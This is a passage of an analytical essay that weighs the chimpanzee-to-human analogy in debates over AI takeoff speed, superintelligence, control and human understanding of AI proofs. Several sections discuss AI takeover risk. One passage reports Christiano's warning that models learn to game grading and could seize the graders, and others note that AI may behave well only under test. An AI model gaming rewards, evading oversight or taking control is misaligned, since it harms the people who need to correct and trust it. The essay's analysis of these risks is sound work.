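In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo splits Christiano's argument into two questions. The first is whether simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. The second is whether developers will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AI systems. Ngo tentatively gave a 50% chance of yes to the first and 30% to the second. If the answers are independent, the chance that both are yes is only 15%.

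If the answer to the first question is no, the human leap may have been abrupt whatever selection favoured. One possible reason is that a steady improvement in copying accuracy could make culture suddenly worthwhile. If each generation copies a technique correctly with probability p, the technique lasts for about 1/(1 − p) generations on average, which is 10 generations at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Ngo gave a 40% chance that animals lack culture mainly because it is of little use until they have other skills. He gave 45% to an explanation closer to Christiano's, that skills such as language are hard for selection to favour because they are useless without a partner, and 15% to cultural skills being too complex to evolve easily.

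On the second question, Ngo points out that AI researchers largely neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version of them. Developers also set up a training process that adjusts a modern AI system automatically, rather than designing its details themselves, and they may not understand the system well enough to notice which change would help most. An overlooked idea can become more powerful with delay, because developers will have more computing power to exploit it when they find it.

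The 15% figure makes Christiano's position look weaker than it is. His argument requires developers to reward useful ability, but not to find every simple improvement at once. Natural selection did not reward technological ability in this way. Overlooked ideas would make progress uneven, but a leap as large as the one from chimpanzees to humans would require every competing developer to miss an enormous improvement for a long time.

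### Culture as a one-time gain

If culture explains most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, AI may have no comparable gap left to cross. Yudkowsky considered a version of this objection in 2013. In that version, the Moon landing exaggerates how much more a single human brain can do than a chimpanzee's, because humans are more numerous and communicate much better. A species may also cross the threshold of accumulating knowledge only once, and later improvements to the brain would then bring much smaller gains.

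Yudkowsky accepts that humans crossed such thresholds but doubts that they have gained most of the possible benefit. People can only teach one another slowly, whereas AI systems could copy complete skills to one another. Printing also seems to have brought larger gains than writing did, which would be odd if most of the benefit had come when people first began to share knowledge. He acknowledges, however, that the first 1% of knowledge-sharing might be worth more than the other 99%.

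The AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) estimates how large the one-time gain could have been in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. A "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point where an AI's abilities suddenly expand into many fields while the methods that kept it safe stop working. Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, which gives about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. In most animals, nearly all of this learning is lost when the individual dies, and only a small genetic change carries over. If human culture preserved one part in 10,000 of each generation's learning, it would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

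On this account, culture removed a bottleneck, and individual brains could have improved gradually throughout. AI training has no such bottleneck. Developers spend most of their computing power directly on learning and keep the results, and they train language models on accumulated human knowledge from the start. They usually train each new model from scratch, but Pope notes that each one uses far more computing power than the last. If each model used ten times as much as its predecessor, perfectly reusing the computation from all earlier models would add only about 11% to the new model's own.

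Critics reply that Pope's history is speculative. Animals could already pass on learning through imitation and other means, as when the Zambian chimpanzees learned to use a puzzle box by watching others. If preserving more of each generation's learning was so valuable, it is unclear why animals did not use these channels more. Culture may instead have started a new kind of evolution, in which techniques and ideas vary, spread and compete across many brains. AI systems might start something similar, and nobody understands the human case well enough to rule that out. Pope can answer that imitation alone does not make learning accumulate, since none of the Zambian chimpanzees improved on what they had copied. That makes his account plausible, but it does not establish that the bottleneck in passing on learning explains the whole leap.

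Another reply to Pope applies his own reasoning to AI systems, which also discard much of what they learn. In 2023, a user could explain something new to OpenAI's GPT-4 and find that the model had lost it in the next conversation. If millions of running copies could pool what they learned and build on it, AI might make a one-time gain of its own. The gain would probably be much smaller than Pope's factor of 100,000, because companies use far less than 100,000 times as much computing power to run models as to train them. But it could still be large, and it would affect every field in which people use AI.

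Pope's title also overstates his conclusion. If human abilities had risen steadily over tens of millions of years, people would reasonably count that as evidence against a sudden leap in AI, so the actual history must be at least some evidence for one. This evidence gets weaker as one becomes more confident in Pope's explanation, but it would be zero only if the explanation were certain.

Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible by other routes. AI systems could contribute to AI research, which would produce better systems that contribute more, or they could seek out new data that gives them useful abilities. He expects both to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture. Some critics think the first route is much the same process as human culture, since people also become more capable by improving how they train the next generation.

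### A worked example with computing power

In the simplest version of the argument, tripling the size of a brain or its AI equivalent brings a leap like the one from chimpanzees to humans. Rough arithmetic can test this claim, but it is only an illustration because nobody knows how to convert brain size into computing power.

Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so each year developers need about a sixth as much computing power to reach the same performance. If brain size corresponds to computing power, efficiency gains alone provide the equivalent of a threefold increase in brain size in log 3 / log 6 = 0.61 years, or about 7 months.

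Brain size might correspond more closely to an AI model's size, meaning the number of adjustable values it has. Training a model takes computing power roughly proportional to its size multiplied by the amount of training data. Developers often increase both in proportion, so the computing power needed grows with the square of model size. A model three times as large then needs nine times the computing power, which efficiency gains provide in about 15 months.

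The sixfold rate may be too high for this purpose. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public model designs and datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better models improved it 3.7-fold. If these gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. The experiments left out the later stages of training and anything companies had not published, so they probably understate progress at the leading companies.

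| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for a threefold gain | Time for a ninefold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 7 months | 15 months |
| 1.9-fold | 21 months | 42 months |

About four years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If the sixfold rate held throughout, that period contains about three 15-month intervals or six 7-month ones, even without counting the extra hardware that companies bought. AI improved greatly in that time, and in some fields the total improvement may rival the gap between chimpanzees and humans. But AI did not make even three improvements of that size.

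Tripling model size or computing power therefore does not reliably bring a chimpanzee-to-human leap. Larger brains do not reliably bring one in primates either. Chimpanzees have much larger brains than macaques but do little better on most of the Primate Cognition Test Battery. Perhaps brain size mattered less than design or culture in human evolution, or perhaps a larger brain made such a difference only near one threshold. The threshold explanation is consistent with this evidence, but it is much less useful for prediction, because the comparison with chimpanzees does not show where AI's threshold would be or whether AI has already passed it.

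### The pace of AI progress in 2025 and 2026

Progress is fast if ability rises a lot in a short time. It is discontinuous if ability jumps far above its previous trend with no intermediate stages. The chimpanzee argument is mainly about discontinuity, but a takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous, because ability can rise smoothly and still too quickly for society to adjust.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some of the best recent evidence on the pace of AI progress. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026),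 scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from all developers.

These numbers amount to about two years of progress at the old rate in one year, which is very different from a leap from chimpanzee to human ability. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

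OpenAI's data show a much larger change of slope. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the company's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

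Even this does not establish a discontinuity. Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight segments with a bend between them, a method that looks for changes of slope rather than jumps. With only a few models since February, a steep slope is hard to distinguish from a jump. The figures also may not reflect progress on other kinds of text, because the test text came from OpenAI's own code.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Models' abilities could therefore jump even while loss falls smoothly. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's data, describes a marked jump in ability from Claude Fable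 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, to an unreleased model from November. That would count as a discontinuity only if the gap were much larger than expected from the recent trend, which is already steep.

Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, less than outsiders had typically estimated. This fits Yudkowsky's view that algorithms matter more than hardware, but it does not show that one small change in design can transform AI, because progress can come from many modest improvements. In Patel and Han's experiments, most of the progress came from better data, which is closer to Pope's view that AI gains new abilities mainly when developers improve what it learns from.

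AI systems are already contributing to this progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic to AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it. Such assistance is the first of Pope's two routes to a fast takeoff, and it supports Christiano's prediction that AI would be moderately good at improving AI before it was extremely good at it.

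The length of that intermediate stage is much less certain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. He writes that, on a naive extrapolation, AI systems are less than a year from full recursive self-improvement, in which they build better successors that do the same in turn. But much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. If AI helps less with choosing research questions or interpreting ambiguous results, those tasks could increasingly limit the pace. Takeoff could be very fast if AI helps just as much with them, even without a leap like the one from chimpanzees to humans.

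## Would smarter AI stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees?

Whether progress is fast or slow, it may lead to AI systems far more intelligent than people. Writers on AI risk also use chimpanzees to describe that situation. They conclude that AI could be at least as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above chimpanzees, that it would control humanity's future, and that people would be unable to understand it. Each conclusion needs its own evidence, because people might lose control to an AI they understand well, and an AI that nobody understands might have no power over anyone.

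### A single scale of intelligence

Yudkowsky draws the scale of intelligence as a horizontal line in *My Childhood Role Model*, on the website Read the Sequences. A mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Albert Einstein are all near the left end, and the line continues far to the right. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar scale in *Superintelligence* (2014). If they are right, an AI that reaches the level of an ordinary person needs to improve only a little more to pass the best scientists, and it could improve far beyond them.

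Yudkowsky measures the distance between minds by differences in brain design. He notes that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain structures and differ by minor genetic tweaks at most. Chimpanzees have those structures too, but people are genetically much closer to one another than to chimpanzees. But small differences in design may not mean small differences in what people can do.

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), the philosopher Magnus Vinding tests this comparison using Elo ratings in chess. He puts a novice at around 800, the highest human rating (Magnus Carlsen's) at 2882, and the best possible machine at an estimated 3600. The best human is therefore about 2,080 points above a novice but only 718 below the best possible machine. A player rated d points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half.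 Carlsen's expected score against the machine would be 1.6%, or about three draws and no wins in 100 games. Against Carlsen, the novice could expect about one point in 160,000 games.

Computers also took a long time to cross the human range in chess. They first beat novices in the 1950s and beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, with about a million times as much computing power. AI moved much faster in mathematics. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it often made mistakes in school arithmetic. Less than four years later, the company's AI agents settled a famous question about the flow of fluids, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). These times depend on how quickly developers improved their methods and added computing power, so neither is a clean measure of how wide the human range is.

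The ceiling in chess is also uncertain. CCRL, a group that tests chess engines, has already rated the strongest ones above 3600. Its ratings come from games between engines, so they are not strictly comparable with Carlsen's. Even so, either the estimate was probably too low or the two scales have diverged.

Even an accurate ceiling for chess would be weak evidence about other fields. Chess is probably a draw when both sides play perfectly, so a player who makes few enough mistakes can draw against a much better one. If one engine wins 10% of its games against another and draws the rest, the Elo formula puts them just 35 points apart, no matter how many more moves ahead the winner calculates. Science and engineering have no such limit, because a better scientist can move on to harder problems.

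Much of the gap between a novice and Carlsen also comes from practice and from studying what earlier players discovered. Two people with very similar brains can be a thousand rating points apart, so Yudkowsky may be right that human brains are close in design and Vinding may also be right that human performance varies widely. If so, the similarity of human brains gives little reason to expect AI to pass quickly from ordinary to exceptional human performance.

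A single scale also assumes that one number can describe very different minds. The general factor G, which ranks primate species, lends this some support, but it comes from animals with broadly similar brains. AI systems have much stranger combinations of strengths and weaknesses. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon guessed nearly three times as often as Argon, although it scored nine points higher on the firm's overall index.

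Models may guess because of how they were trained rather than because they lack ability, so these figures do not refute a general scale. But they do show that a model's position on such a scale is a poor guide to whether people can rely on its answers.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, can accept all this. On the book's website, *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?* concedes that it is hard to rank two siblings if one composes better music and the other writes better novels. But if one is better at two thousand things and the other at one, calling them equals seems silly. The book's argument requires only that AI will eventually surpass people at skills of immense practical importance.

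This reply works, but it gives up most of what the scale was meant to show. A list of skills at which AI is better does not show how much better it is or what it could do as a result. Counting skills can also mislead, because one weakness may spoil a long project. Suppose a project has 20 steps that require different skills, and an AI succeeds at each step 99% of the time. It will complete the project 82% of the time. If its chance of success at one step is only 50%, this falls to 41%. People could do that step themselves, which would make the AI useful sooner but leave it dependent on them.

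### Whether the smarter species takes control

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the argument about control its best-known name, the "gorilla problem", in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. You On AI Field Guide's *Stuart Russell* sets out the steps. The ancestors of gorillas and humans separated about ten million years ago, and one branch became more intelligent. The future of gorillas now depends on what humans choose to do. Russell asks why people would end up in a better position if they built something substantially more intelligent than themselves. Humans endangered gorillas without needing to hate them, and an AI could likewise harm people by pursuing an objective that leaves out their wellbeing.

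*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online essay, objects that the chimpanzee comparison generalises from a single case. Chimpanzees are presumably smarter than leopards but do not control them, and leopards sometimes kill chimpanzees. The essay finds no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls its ecosystem. Humans seem to have crossed some threshold that other animals have not, and it is an open question whether AI would cross another.

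The writer David Chapman argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. In his view, powerful technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, through cultural evolution rather than any increase in innate intelligence. If so, individual ability gave humans no control over other species until they could draw on a large body of what people had achieved together.

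Chapman's dates are too late. Other readers point out that early humans already depended on cooking and other learned ways of preparing food, and that hunter-gatherers had sophisticated technology. Long before farming, people had spread to Australia and the Americas, where many large animals died out after people arrived, though researchers still dispute how much of this was due to hunting. But an earlier date does not show that raw intelligence was enough, since these people also relied on techniques they had learned from others.

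Another reader uses game theory to explain why stronger animals often leave weaker ones alone. Suppose two animals want the same food, which has value V, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury with harm C. An animal that wins with probability p gains pV − (1 − p)C on average, so fighting is worthwhile only if p is greater than C/(V + C). If the harm is three times the food's value, the animal needs a better than 75% chance of winning. Nearly equal rivals will therefore tend to avoid fights, even if one is a little stronger or smarter.

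Intelligence can even be a disadvantage. If two drivers speed towards each other and one visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other can avoid a crash only by swerving, however clever they are. But an AI could make such commitments too, perhaps more credibly than people can. Restraint also disappears as p approaches 1, which is roughly its value when humans with guns face gorillas. The argument from game theory is therefore reassuring only while people can still seriously harm an AI.

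AI may not take as long as humans did to gain power. Raising and training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, whereas a developer can copy a trained AI in minutes. Language models also start with accumulated knowledge that early humans lacked. And many copies can work together, so they can quickly achieve more than one copy could alone.

An AI system can run as thousands of copies at once, which no mathematician can do. OpenAI used this ability to study the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem was whether a smooth flow can break down, or "blow up", in a finite time. According to Quanta Magazine, 10,000 autonomous agents found that it can. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account, which says that the agents took about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, and that another AI system needed 17 more hours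 to put the proof into a form that a computer could check. That is about 270 messages per agent, or three an hour. If every agent worked throughout, they put in 880,000 hours, which would take one person 440 years at 2,000 hours a year, though an hour of an agent's work need not equal an hour of a mathematician's.

The agents also depended on people. OpenAI began the project after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, so its researchers had reason to think a solution was within reach. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on related problems for almost a year, with a lot of help from AI. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before it was released, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

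The Navier–Stokes agents show how much AI can achieve collectively, but they worked on a problem that people had chosen for them. Whether AI takes control depends on what it tries to do as well as what it can do. The gorilla comparison leaves out an important difference, which is that people build AI, while gorillas did not build humans. People choose what an AI learns from, decide what behaviour to reward, and can test copies of it in thousands of situations before releasing it. Russell himself proposes that developers build machines that are uncertain what people want, which would give the machines a reason to defer to people. This advantage depends on how well the methods work, however, because a system can behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

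Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) reports that Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that developers reward models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. If cheating earns a higher score than honest work, training will strengthen whatever led the model to cheat. A more capable model can find more ways to cheat, and in the extreme case it could secure high scores by taking control of the computers and people that do the grading.

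None of these steps involves chimpanzees or requires a single scale of intelligence. Better training could remove the danger even if AI were vastly smarter than people, while systems that were only as capable as people but far more numerous could be dangerous if they were trained badly. Evidence about how models behave when they can cheat is therefore much more relevant to Christiano's warning than evidence about apes.

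### Whether people could understand it

Yudkowsky writes that a chimpanzee could not tell Einstein from the village idiot, and suggests that humanity's descendants may not see much difference between them either. Others have predicted that future machines will be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Vinding quotes, replies that goldfish don't understand people because goldfish seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans can think abstractly, and their sciences of mind and computation apply to minds more capable than their own.

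Vinding calls this a "zero-to-one" difference, a step that a species can take only once. In his view, going from no physics to a physics that predicts the motion of planets was a far greater change than any later improvement in accuracy could be. The writer Ramez Naam gives the example of a computer the size of the solar system. People can already calculate how much computing it could do with the energy of its star, and they know the speed of light would delay messages between its parts.

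These examples all concern the general nature of an advanced AI, and knowing its limits is different from understanding what it is doing. A novice playing a chess engine knows the rules and knows that the engine will win, but may not know why it moved a rook. People could know how much energy an AI uses without knowing what it will do next. Hanson and Vinding are right that humans would never be as ignorant of AI as chimpanzees are of humans, but most practical worries are about an AI's particular decisions.

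The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, shows how widely these two kinds of understanding can differ. In November 2026, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with the company's Claude models. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and it came without a readable paper.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they confirmed an AI's proof within a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Dozens of people ran the code successfully, two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent programs checked the proof. People therefore established that the AI's work was correct while understanding little more than the question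 it answered, which chimpanzees cannot do with human work.

The main obstacle to understanding this proof may be its length. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version runs to 60,000 pages. A mathematician who read ten pages a day, 250 days a year, would need 24 years to finish it. Alpöge thinks most of it is probably unnecessary.

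The ideas are also partly familiar to mathematicians. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects the first reactions, including the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the main ideas will take years. Both comments fit Vinding's view better than the comparison with chimpanzees, since a chimpanzee could never extract the ideas from a human proof, however long it had.

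Many mathematicians are still dissatisfied. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that AI's proofs have so far failed to provide insight. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman is milder in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" because he has not convinced himself by studying the arguments. The Lean code settles whether the hypothesis is true, even if it isn't called a proof, but it does not give people the understanding they usually gain from one.

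Readable explanations from AI can mislead readers. OpenAI published both a written Navier–Stokes proof and a Lean version, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the two do not correspond. An AI can change an argument's meaning when translating it into Lean, so a successful check of the Lean proof does not guarantee that the written one is correct. Someone who read only the written version might wrongly believe they understood why the theorem was true.

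Computer checking is also far from universal, even in mathematics. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that only about 45% of the 722 papers OpenAI released in October came with any Lean code. Of the roughly 400 without it, three have since been retracted because of a sign error.

Some of the current lack of understanding exists for a simpler reason, that people no longer need to understand a result to publish it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because of this. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers write that AI lets authors make progress on important problems without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. They worried that such authors could not answer basic questions about their own papers.

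STOC now requires every submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. According to the conference's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes, and reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. STOC received 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years, but nobody knows how many authors didn't understand their own submissions. The rule is based on the assumption that authors can understand AI-generated results if they make the effort, which is much more hopeful than the chimpanzee comparison.

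Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because people can state a question exactly and let a simple program check the answer. They have no such program for checking an AI's plan to reorganise a company or its advice on foreign policy. There they would have to rely on experiments, the AI's record, and its explanations, which might not match its actual reasons. They would still understand far more of what the AI was doing than a chimpanzee understands of human affairs, but possibly too little to notice a harmful plan in time.
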